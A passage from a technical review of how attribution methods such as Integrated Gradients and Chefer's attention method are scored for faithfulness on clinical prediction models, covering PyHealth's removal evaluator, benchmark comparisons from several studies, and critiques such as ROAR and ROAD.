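The sign reversal in step 3 makes sense for patients the model predicts will survive, because the entries that support survival are those with the most negative attributions for death. For these patients, the code measures the fall in the probability of survival. The reversal doesn't work for the Chefer method, because its attributions are never negative and reversing their signs ranks the least relevant entries first.

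Step 3 never happens with PyHealth's default filter, because it marks predictions below 0.5 as "ignore", not as "negative". Only a custom filter triggers the reversal. The documentation is misleading on this point, since it states that the evaluator scores both positive and negative predictions.

For rare outcomes, the filter discards nearly all patients. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the StageNet model that predicts diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, has an accuracy of 0.9951 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.168. If they used the usual threshold of 0.5, a model with these scores would predict the condition in at most about five patients per 1,000. They explained roughly 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task, so under the default filter, this model's faithfulness scores would be based on about five patients or fewer. The PyHealth evaluator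 prints a warning when fewer than 10% of samples pass the filter, but it still returns a score.

Because step 4 uses separate thresholds, a cut-off of 10% removes the top tenth of the diagnosis codes and the top tenth of the laboratory values, even if the model relies almost entirely on codes. The scores therefore test only how a method ranks features within each type, not whether it is right to rank a creatinine of 3.2 above a pneumonia code.

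In step 5, PyHealth always replaces a removed code with padding, because averaging code numbers or adding noise to them would be meaningless. If this would leave a patient with no codes, PyHealth keeps the first code, since models such as StageNet require at least one. It keeps the times between visits at every cut-off.

The evaluator can replace a removed measurement in three ways. The default is zero, which, like the default reference of 0.01, is usually realistic only if the hospital has standardised its values. The "mean" option uses the average at the same position across the batch, the group of patients that the software processes together. The "noise" option replaces the value with a random number, although the documentation describes it as adding noise. The random numbers have a mean of zero and the same spread for every measurement in the input, so if platelet counts in the hundreds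 share an input with lactate, a lactate of 4.1 could become −90. The evaluator draws these numbers once per cut-off, whereas Samek and colleagues, who also used random values, repeated each run ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

The evaluator also warns that attribution quality is poor whenever sufficiency is higher than comprehensiveness. The ranking B, C would trigger this warning, as would a random ranking on average, but a perfect ranking can trigger it too. If a model's evidence is spread evenly over 100 codes, removing the top few hardly changes the prediction and keeping only the top few changes it greatly, however the codes are ranked.

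### Choices that can move a score

**Padding.** The evaluator counts the padded positions in short records when it works out what 10% of the entries is. Suppose a patient has 20 codes, 12 with positive attributions and 8 with negative ones, and shares a batch with someone who has 100. If the model ignores padding, the gradient there is zero, and Integrated Gradients gives each of the 80 padded positions exactly 0. The number of real codes that the evaluator removes then depends heavily on the padding:

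| Cut-off | Integrated Gradients, no padding | Integrated Gradients, 80 padded positions | Random scores at all 100 positions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The count stops at 12 because the threshold has reached 0. The evaluator removes every entry at or above the threshold, so it removes all 12 positive codes and the padding, and leaves the 8 negative codes. Removing more of the codes that raise risk generally raises comprehensiveness, and keeping more of them lowers sufficiency. So the same patient with the same attributions can score better in a batch with longer records.

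The last column shows a more worrying problem. If a random ranking includes the padded positions, most of its removals fall on padding, while Integrated Gradients ranks the real codes first. At the 10% cut-off, Integrated Gradients removes ten codes and the random ranking removes two on average. Part of its lead over chance would then come from separating codes from padding rather than from identifying the diagnoses that matter. A fair random ranking would shuffle only the real entries. Fan and colleagues describe their random baseline only as "randomly highlighting features", so it isn't clear whether theirs included padding.

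**Signed or absolute ranking.** PyHealth's evaluator ranks entries by signed attribution, with the strongest risk-raising entries first, but many users sort by absolute value instead. The two rankings give different scores if the worked example is changed so that the bias is 0 and E has a weight of −1.5, which leaves the patient's probability at 0.881. The signed ranking still starts with A and B and has a comprehensiveness of 0.496. The absolute ranking starts with A and E, because E influences the prediction more than B does, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.222 because removing E raises the risk.

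Signed ranking suits a score that measures a fall in probability, but it leaves risk-lowering entries almost untested. For example, if a corneal injury code lowers the model's predicted risk for a high-risk patient, a faithful method puts that code at the bottom of the ranking. A method that exaggerates the code's effect tenfold also puts it at the bottom, so the two methods get the same faithfulness score.

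By default, Integrated Gradients in PyHealth compares each code with the unknown-code token, while the evaluator replaces the code with padding. The attribution therefore describes how the prediction changes when a diagnosis becomes an unidentified one, while the removal score describes how it changes when the diagnosis disappears from the record.

In a model that only adds up weights, the mismatch doesn't change the signed order. If the unknown code had a weight of 0.7 in the original example, the attributions of the logit would be 1.3, 0.3, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.2. C would then have a negative attribution, even though it raises the risk compared with an empty position. In a heavily padded batch, C would rank below the padding and the evaluator would never remove it. Even without padding, the top two codes by absolute attribution would change from A and B to A and E. When codes interact, the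 signed order can change as well. For measurements, the default reference is 0.01 and the default replacement is 0, so the mismatch is usually trivial.

A similar mismatch affects the output, since Integrated Gradients in PyHealth explains the logit and the scores measure changes in the probability.

With the default cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, the ranking A, B, C, D, E in the original example scores 0.444 on comprehensiveness and 0.111 on sufficiency, compared with 0.496 and 0.075 at cut-offs of 20% and 40%. The evaluator always selects at least one code, so in this five-code record the four smallest default cut-offs all remove only A, while 50% removes three codes. The scores for a patient with few codes therefore depend mostly on the top-ranked code.

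Which method scores higher can also depend on the cut-off. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and replaces removed values with ones based on neighbouring values rather than with zeros. For one mortality model trained on MIMIC-III, Integrated Gradients has a comprehensiveness of 0.057 at the 10% cut-off, ahead of attention at 0.045. At 20%, attention leads by 0.091 to 0.082, and it stays ahead at every larger cut-off.

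### Has the code changed since the March 2026 benchmark?

According to PyHealth's June 2026 documentation, patients with negative predictions get a value of 0 when a user asks for a separate score at each cut-off. According to the November version, the evaluator scores these patients by the probability of the negative class, which is what the code now does. The calculation may have changed between the two versions, or the newer text may correct an outdated description.

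The June documentation also lists a plain probability threshold as an outdated setting that the filter has replaced, so the way the evaluator selects patients had already changed by then. The cut-offs, replacement options and formulas are the same in both versions.

Fan and colleagues don't state in their paper which version they ran, or which cut-offs, replacement value and filter they chose. The filter probably matters most, because it determines whether the scores describe all the sampled patients or only the few predicted to have the outcome.

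## How Integrated Gradients ranks in removal benchmarks

Fan and colleagues trained StageNet, a Transformer and StageAttn (StageNet with an extra attention layer) on three MIMIC-IV tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each of the nine combinations is a model-task pair. On about 1,000 samples per pair, they compared six attribution methods and a random ranking by their combined score, comprehensiveness times (1 − sufficiency). They then counted the pairs in which one method scored higher than another:

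| Opponent | Wins for Integrated Gradients | Wins for Chefer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| LIME | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 8 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GIM | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Chefer | 2 of 6 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 4 of 6 |

Chefer has only six pairs because it needs attention weights, which StageNet lacks.

Both methods beat nearly everything else, but Chefer's four wins in six pairs are weak evidence that it is the better of the two. If each pair were a fair coin toss, Chefer would have a 34% chance of winning at least four. Six pairs can't support Fan and colleagues' claim that Chefer "consistently produces the most faithful attributions".

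The results against the weaker methods are firmer. Integrated Gradients beat LIME in all nine pairs, which would happen by chance only once in 512 tries if the two methods were equally likely to win each pair. Its lead over Kernel SHAP is less secure, because it won seven of the nine pairs, and chance alone would produce at least seven wins about 9% of the time. These calculations somewhat overstate the evidence because they treat the pairs as independent, when all nine share one hospital's patients and three related architectures.

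Integrated Gradients came first in at most four of the nine pairs. It lost four to Chefer and a fifth to GIM, on a StageNet model where Chefer doesn't apply. Fan and colleagues note that GIM practically reduces to input times gradient on a model without attention. In that case, a single-gradient calculation apparently did better than a 50-step path. Fan and colleagues also say that when Integrated Gradients isn't first, it is close behind the leader.

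### Poor models and small budgets

Some of the nine models predict badly. The Transformer gets length of stay right only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet and 58% for StageAttn. On diabetic ketoacidosis, no model has an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.11. Mortality is the only task on which all three architectures do well, with areas between 0.61 and 0.70.

The scores are still valid for a poorly trained model, but they matter less to a hospital, which wouldn't use one. Poor training also makes it harder to compare the two leading methods, Integrated Gradients and Chefer. Fan and colleagues attribute Chefer's weak result on the length-of-stay Transformer to poor training. If Integrated Gradients won that comparison, excluding it leaves Chefer with four wins out of five. If each method were equally likely to win each comparison, Chefer would have a 19% chance of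 winning at least four.

LIME may have ranked last partly because it used only 200 variants per prediction. A regression with more entries than variants can't determine each entry's coefficient from the data alone. But with the 5,000 variants that Ribeiro and colleagues used, LIME would need about 1,600 hours for the full mortality dataset instead of 64.

Integrated Gradients is 36% faster than LIME with 200 variants, so it would take about 41 hours on the same dataset if that means 36% less time, or 47 hours if it means 36% higher speed. Chefer would take roughly three hours. If the two leaders are about equally faithful, as these results suggest, Chefer's shorter running time is a good reason to use it on a model that has attention.

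### Measurements from intensive care

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses models that predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay longer than seven days. Their inputs are the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, without diagnosis codes. The data are 28,626 of these 48-hour episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, each with more than 130 variables.

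The five models differ mainly in how they represent a reading. The discrete Transformer sorts values into bins, and a second version first learns to forecast upcoming values. STraTS and HyMaTE feed the raw number through a small network, and BAT works on a grid of times and variables.

Yeo and colleagues built an alternative to Integrated Gradients. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a few active components, learns a dictionary of clinical patterns, such as rising creatinine with falling urine output. A second network, the selector, then picks the patterns behind each prediction. The researchers compared their method with raw attention and several other methods, including TSR, which rescales gradient-based attributions by time step and feature, and TimeSHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP for sequences.

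In the main test, they replaced each removed reading with the patient's nearest reading in time of the same variable. The table gives the resulting AOPC, here a summary of comprehensiveness over the cut-offs, averaged over tasks and datasets:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | TSR | Integrated Gradients | Attention | TimeSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
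| Discrete, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | – | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Integrated Gradients comes second on STraTS, fourth on HyMaTE and third on the rest. It usually scores close to TSR, which is well ahead only on HyMaTE. On the discrete model the two differ by 0.003, which equals the bootstrap standard deviation of each score. Scores can be compared within a row, but less reliably between rows, because models differ in how sharply their outputs react to any change.

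The sparse autoencoder leads on four models, but Yeo and colleagues trained its selector on a task much like the test: picking patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when dropped. This gave it an advantage over Integrated Gradients, which has no such training. They did tune Integrated Gradients a little, by trying two reference inputs, a zero embedding and the variable's median value, and keeping the median because it scored better.

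### How the replacement value changes the ranks

Yeo and colleagues repeated the test in two other ways. In one they deleted the reading, and in the other they replaced it with the variable's median in the training data.

| Model | Deletion: Integrated Gradients | Deletion: attention | Median: Integrated Gradients | Median: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
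| Discrete, pretrained | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| HyMaTE | 0.066 | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| BAT | 0.091 | – | 0.069 | – |
| STraTS | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.019 |

When inputs are deleted, attention beats Integrated Gradients on three of the four models that have scores for both methods, two of them by a wide margin. When inputs are replaced with the median instead, Integrated Gradients beats attention on all four. It also ranks first among all methods on three of the five models and second on the other two, although its leads over TSR are at most 0.002.

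The median is also the reference input for Integrated Gradients, which probably explains much of this. In the discrete models, a reading's embedding is the sum of three parts, one each for the variable, the value and the time. The reference changes only the value, so Integrated Gradients credits a reading for having an unusual value but not for being present.

Suppose a patient's lactate is exactly at the median. Integrated Gradients gives the reading an attribution of 0, even if the model treats the presence of a lactate test as a warning sign because doctors order it for patients they are worried about. Deleting the reading removes that warning sign, so the prediction changes in a way Integrated Gradients didn't measure. Replacing the reading with the median keeps the warning sign. Raw attention scores the whole entry, including its presence, so it should do better under deletion.

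Yeo and colleagues point out that replacing an entry with a zero embedding comes closer to measuring the entry's presence. They don't report how Integrated Gradients scored under each replacement, so it isn't clear whether a zero embedding would have closed the gap between Integrated Gradients and attention under deletion.

Replacing a removed value with the nearest reading in time is a harsher test for every method. If creatinine was 3.2 this morning and 3.1 last night, replacing one with the other barely changes the record, however much the model relies on creatinine. The score then reflects what a single reading adds to its neighbours, which is reasonable to measure but doesn't tell a clinician whether the model used creatinine.

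A method's score can depend heavily on how entries are removed. Dynamask, which searches for the set of entries whose removal changes the prediction most, scores 0.252 on STraTS when entries are deleted, far ahead of every other method. Its score drops to 0.076 when they are replaced with the median and 0.034 when they are replaced with the nearest reading. Integrated Gradients scores about twice as high as Dynamask with the nearest reading.

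### Worse than chance on sufficiency

Yeo and colleagues' main score leaves out sufficiency, which measures how well the top-ranked readings alone preserve the prediction. Integrated Gradients does much worse on this measure. For the discrete mortality model on MIMIC-III, keeping only the 10% of readings that Integrated Gradients ranks highest lowers the prediction by 0.164, while keeping a random 10% lowers it by 0.056. Across five mortality models on two datasets, Integrated Gradients does worse than the random ranking in seven of the ten cases when results are averaged over the cut-offs.

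Attention and TSR also do worse than random selection on that first model, so the result isn't specific to Integrated Gradients. The way dropped readings are replaced may be the cause. Each takes its neighbour's value, so the record keeps much of its shape and a random tenth of the readings is enough to preserve the prediction. The top tenth consists of the readings with the strongest effects in either direction, and keeping only those could easily distort the record more.

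Fan and colleagues' combined score would not show this failure. On the same model, Integrated Gradients has an average comprehensiveness of 0.092 and an average sufficiency of 0.093, so its combined score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), is 0.092 × 0.907 = 0.083. The random ranking gets 0.001 because its comprehensiveness is almost zero. When changes in probability are this small, 1 − sufficiency stays close to 1 and the combined score depends almost entirely on comprehensiveness. Winning all nine comparisons with the random ranking may therefore be weak evidence that the top-ranked entries suffice for the prediction.

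### Newer patients and sick organs

Yeo and colleagues also applied the discrete mortality model trained on MIMIC-III, without retraining, to MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards. The model predicted as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.864 compared with 0.861, but the attribution methods' AOPC scores fell. Integrated Gradients dropped from 0.086 to 0.045 and TSR from 0.088 to 0.046, while attention dropped only from 0.100 to 0.097 and the sparse autoencoder from 0.149 to 0.130.

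Part of the drop may come from the data, since Integrated Gradients scores 0.070 for a discrete model trained on MIMIC-IV from the start. But attention's score barely fell with the same model and the same new patients, so the gradient-based rankings seem to have got worse relative to attention. Yeo and colleagues don't explain why, but the reference medians may fit the newer patients less well. A hospital that checks its attributions only when it installs a model can't assume that the result will hold for later patients, even if the model's accuracy does.

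They also measured plausibility using the SOFA score, which doctors use to rate how badly each organ system is failing. A method scored higher if its top-ranked readings were the ones that indicate severe organ failure, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.545 and 0.596 on the five models. No method exceeded 0.625, so none agrees closely with SOFA.

A method can score well on plausibility but poorly on removal. WinIT, which removes a variable over a window of time and measures the effect, has the highest SOFA agreement of any method on STraTS, at 0.621, but its AOPC is only 0.032, less than half that of Integrated Gradients.

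### When opposite effects cancel

Yeo and colleagues rank readings by the absolute size of their attributions, so the top of the list mixes readings that raise the risk with readings that lower it. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this makes the usual scores unfair to Integrated Gradients, because the effects cancel when researchers remove both kinds at once.

For example, a model that adds up the effects of its inputs might predict a risk of 0.50 for a patient. A high lactate contributes +0.20, a normal blood pressure −0.18, and two minor findings +0.05 and +0.04. A perfect ranking by size, regardless of sign, removes the lactate and the blood pressure first. The risk falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.48, a net fall of 0.02. A poor ranking that removes the two minor findings first lowers the risk by 0.09, so it scores better on comprehensiveness.

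Jang and colleagues propose to remove the points one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes. Their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

where xₖ is the input without its k highest-ranked points, F gives the probabilities of all the classes, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. In the example, the good ranking moves the risk by 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38 and the poor one by 0.09. With two classes, death and survival, every change counts twice, so the scores are 0.76 and 0.18.

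They tested 14 methods on 22,988 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with a small recurrent network that predicts death from 32 variables over 48 hours. They replaced removed points with zeros. Half of the methods appear here:

| Method | CPD, first 50 points | Comprehensiveness, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 0.006 |
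| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.234 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.071 | −0.003 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.127 |

Plain Integrated Gradients ranks second of the 14 methods by CPD and seventh by comprehensiveness, where its score is indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.006). ContraLSP, a recent method that learns which points to mask, ranks second by comprehensiveness and last by CPD.

The sign of the attributions accounts for at least some of this. In a smaller comparison, Jang and colleagues masked the top 10% of points and counted how often the model kept its original prediction. It did so 97.4% of the time when they ranked the points by absolute attribution, and 85.5% of the time when they ranked the same attributions with their signs, so that only points supporting the prediction came first. This lower rate is a better result than any of the three recent time-series methods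 in the comparison achieved.

Jang and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked points first, which should not change the prediction, but it did for Extrmask and ContraLSP. These methods tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction, so influential points end up at the bottom of their rankings. This supports Jang and colleagues' criticism of comprehensiveness, since the two methods that score highest on it miss points the model uses.

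### Problems with the cumulative score

CPD also has a weakness, because its score depends on how much positive and negative points alternate in the removal order. Suppose four findings contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3 to the logit, for a total of 0. All four have the same absolute attribution, so any order ranks them correctly. If positive and negative findings are removed alternately, starting with a positive one, the probability moves between 0.50 and 0.05 four times, for a total movement of 1.81. If both positive findings are removed first, removing the second changes little because the probability is already near zero, and the total is 1.00. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternation can inflate the score and say that nobody should use the signs to arrange it. But methods may still differ in how much their rankings alternate, even if nobody intends it.

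The size of the lead also depends on what replaces the removed points. In a test that removed 10% of the points, Integrated Gradients scored 0.549 with zeros as the replacement, ahead of GradSHAP at 0.522. With averages, it scored 0.243 and GradSHAP 0.250, a difference well within the error. Zero is the reference input for Integrated Gradients in this study, so the method again did relatively better when the replacement matched its reference. It comfortably beat the masking methods with either replacement.

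GradSHAP scores almost the same as Integrated Gradients in these benchmarks. It samples random points between references and the input, much as expected gradients does. In Yeo and colleagues' mortality results, the two methods' AOPC scores never differ by more than 0.002, so sampling the path at random apparently makes little difference to the order of the top readings.

TIMING, Jang and colleagues' variant of Integrated Gradients, keeps random stretches of the patient's real record unchanged along the path, so that the intermediate inputs look less artificial. It no longer satisfies completeness, but it raises CPD from 0.342 to 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.021. The rank of plain Integrated Gradients is more robust than that gain. When a Transformer or a convolutional network replaced the recurrent one, the plain method came second of the eight tested, behind TIMING.

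### Images

The high ranks on clinical data carry over only partly to images. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and two Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention. Their deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are replaced in ranked order, so lower is better. They averaged it over three replacements: black, uniform grey and a blurred copy of the photograph.

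On ViT-B/16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients scored 0.186 and ranked ninth of the ten entries, ahead of only Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/32, with patches twice as wide, it scored 0.190 and ranked fifth. Two of the ten entries are versions of Schinagl and colleagues' own explainer, whose lead is unsurprising because they trained it directly on the deletion score and its counterpart for adding pixels back. But Integrated Gradients also ranked below several methods that were not trained on these scores.

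Methods that use attention again gave mixed results. LeGrad, which uses the gradient with respect to the attention scores, scored better than Integrated Gradients on the first model (0.167 against 0.186) and slightly worse on the second (0.192 against 0.190). It was also faster, taking 0.006 seconds per image compared with 0.251 for Integrated Gradients. A method that combines attention with Integrated Gradients also did better than Integrated Gradients alone on the first model and worse on the second. The rankings reversed even though the two models differ mainly in patch size, which is a small change.

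*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests both of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's methods on ViT-B/16 with 565 images. Its pixel-flipping score is the area under the output curve over the first 20% of flips, and lower is again better. The 2021 method, the one in PyHealth, scored 7.62 (95% confidence interval 7.47 to 7.76). That is clearly better than the plain gradient, at 8.08 (7.94 to 8.22), but clearly worse than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and scored 7.02 (6.83 to 7.20). A version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention scored best, at 6.43. So Chefer's strong results on patient records don't show that it is the best method for interpreting Transformers in general.

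### Why the studies disagree about attention

The clinical studies agree that Integrated Gradients generally beats methods that sample altered inputs. It beats LIME in all nine of Fan and colleagues' pairs, and TimeSHAP on all five of Yeo and colleagues' models under all three replacements. Jang and colleagues also find that it beats LIME on CPD and comprehensiveness, though LIME does better on sufficiency. Because the lead holds across so many models and replacements, it is probably real, at least for the amount of computation that is practical.

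They seem to clash on attention. Fan and colleagues recommend it over Integrated Gradients, while in Yeo and colleagues' main test it loses on three models of four. Jang and colleagues tested no attention method. The designs differ in several ways that could produce such a clash:

| Study | Order of removal | Replacement | Reference input | Attention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Signed, by PyHealth's default | Padding for codes; unstated for measurements | Unstated | Chefer |
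| Yeo and colleagues | Absolute | Nearest reading, deletion or median | Median | Raw attention |
| Jang and colleagues | Absolute for CPD | Zero or average | Zero | None |

What replaces the removed inputs looks like the biggest reason the benchmarks disagree. PyHealth replaces removed codes with padding, which is similar to deleting them. Yeo and colleagues also find attention ahead of Integrated Gradients on three of four models when inputs are deleted, so much of the disagreement disappears when similar tests are compared.

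The two studies also measure attention differently. Raw attention weights are the same for every outcome, while Chefer's method favours entries that support the outcome being explained. That should help Chefer's method in a test that measures a fall in probability. On the pretrained discrete model, raw attention scored 0.019 with the nearest reading, compared with 0.051 for Integrated Gradients. Chefer's method might have scored higher, but nobody has run it on these models.

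The order of removal helps Integrated Gradients in PyHealth and hurts it in the other two studies. PyHealth's signed ranking removes the entries that raise predicted risk first, so their effects don't cancel out. If Yeo and colleagues had ranked by sign, Integrated Gradients would probably have scored higher on comprehensiveness, perhaps enough to pass TSR, though TSR might also have gained.

The type of input could matter too. A diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so removing it is the same as changing its value. Removing a laboratory result is different from changing its value, and the median reference captures only the change in value. If the test deletes inputs, this would favour Integrated Gradients on codes and attention on measurements. Fan and colleagues' models take both kinds of input, but their win counts aren't broken down by input type.

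A fair test would run Chefer and Integrated Gradients on the same well-trained models, remove features in order of signed attribution for both, and replace the removed features with their values from the reference input. PyHealth already contains both methods and the evaluator, so this would take a few days of computing at most. Records from another hospital would also help, because all three clinical studies use patients from the same hospital in Boston.

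## Whether removal scores measure faithfulness

The benchmarks rank attribution methods by how much a prediction changes when researchers remove the top-ranked entries. This measures faithfulness only if the change reflects how much the model relied on those entries. There are several reasons to doubt that it does, and a few groups have tested the scores by checking whether good attributions score better than bad ones.

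### Records unlike the training data

An altered record may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The predicted probability could then fall because the record is unusual, not because evidence was removed. Suppose every patient in the training data has at least ten laboratory values. If an evaluator deletes all but one of a patient's values, the predicted risk of death might fall from 0.30 to 0.05 or rise to 0.90, and neither result would be reliable evidence of how the model used the deleted values.

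In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the output to fall. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to an odd input. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but the training data barely constrain the output for kinds of input that they don't contain. That output therefore depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

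In an extreme example, a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training. Every attribution then compares the model's prediction for a word with its almost arbitrary prediction for the mask token.

Patient records are probably less vulnerable than this, at least when an evaluator removes only a few entries. Real patients vary in how many diagnoses they have, so a record with 38 of its 40 codes still looks ordinary. Sufficiency scores are more vulnerable because, at a cut-off of 5%, they are based on a record with only two of the 40 codes, which is strange for someone in intensive care.

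How a feature is removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from sentences in five ways and measured how much accuracy two language models lost, assuming that odder inputs cause bigger losses. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On film reviews, zero vectors lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging the predictions over realistic substitute words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. However, a realistic substitute can change what a sentence means, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure oddness alone.

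### Removing features and retraining

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which makes the gaps a normal part of the training data:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the top 10% of features in each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and compare the results with those from removing random features.

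If the retrained model's accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the top-ranked features are informative. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the remaining features may carry the same information. Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores the diagnosis code for kidney failure. A faithful method ranks creatinine first, but when creatinine is removed, the retrained model can learn from the code instead, and accuracy hardly changes.

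Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this with recursive ROAR. After each round, they compute new attributions from the retrained model, then remove another 10%. In the example, the second model relies on the kidney failure code, so the second round removes it too. They tested the method on an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which carry the same information. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not.

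Their score compares two curves. Let pᵢ be the model's performance after masking a share i of the words in ranked order, bᵢ its performance after masking the same share at random, and b₁₀₀ its performance with every word masked. Then

score = Σ (bᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ (bᵢ − b₁₀₀)

with the two end points counted at half weight. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100% means that performance drops to its floor straight away.

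Two of their eight datasets come from MIMIC-III, one about diabetes and one about anaemia. The inputs are words in clinical text, not diagnosis codes. They tested an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention, and RoBERTa, a Transformer. The scores, in percent, are:

| Task and model | Attention | Plain gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
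| Diabetes, RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Anaemia, LSTM | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Anaemia, RoBERTa | – | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

On diabetes, Integrated Gradients ranks last with both models, behind the plain gradient, which needs a fiftieth of the computation. The difference is clear for the LSTM, where the 95% interval runs from 50 to 65 for the plain gradient and from −4 to 20 for Integrated Gradients. For RoBERTa the two intervals just touch. On anaemia the intervals overlap for both models, so neither method is clearly better.

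These results don't generalise to other tasks. On short film reviews with the LSTM, Integrated Gradients scored 37.8 and the plain gradient 7.6. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that the extra computation Integrated Gradients needs is rarely worthwhile. Fan and colleagues' clinical benchmark doesn't show whether the same is true of diagnosis codes, because it didn't include the plain gradient.

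Part of the poor result on diabetes may come from the test itself. The attributions explain the true label, so masking can leak it. Suppose a method ranks "insulin" highly for patients with diabetes, because the word supports the correct answer. For patients without diabetes, the word counts against the correct answer, so it gets a negative score and stays in the text. After masking, "insulin" appears only in the notes of patients without diabetes, and a retrained model can learn this pattern. Accuracy then stays high, and the method looks unfaithful.

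The plain gradient scores in this study are unsigned, so this method would mask "insulin" in both groups and leak less. But the signed methods did better on film reviews, so leakage can't be the whole explanation. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but can't make it look more faithful.

A deeper problem is that retraining replaces the model being examined. In the creatinine example, the attribution was right about the original model, but ordinary ROAR would still give it a lower score because the retrained model found the same information elsewhere. The score depends on what the data contain as well as on what the original model used. The recursive version handles the duplicate, but from the second round onwards it explains models that nobody intends to use. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an architecture,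 not a particular trained model. That suits a researcher choosing a method for a type of network, but a hospital auditing the mortality model it already uses needs a different test.

The cost is also high. With nine levels of masking and five random seeds, each attribution method requires 45 trained networks per dataset.

### Information in the pattern of gaps

Rong, Leemann and colleagues found another kind of leak in ROAR (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022). For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, and the evaluator paints them grey. A retrained model can still classify the picture from the position of the grey patch, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score.

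The same could happen with intensive-care data. If a method ranks lactate highly mainly for patients who die, and the top-ranked values are removed, a retrained model can learn that a missing lactate value predicts death.

They describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

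I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it vanishes if a network can work out the mask from the altered image, which is easy when every removed pixel has the same colour.

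The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the masks from one version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), hides which pixels were removed. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, weighting the four adjacent pixels 1/6 each and the four diagonal pixels 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averaging.

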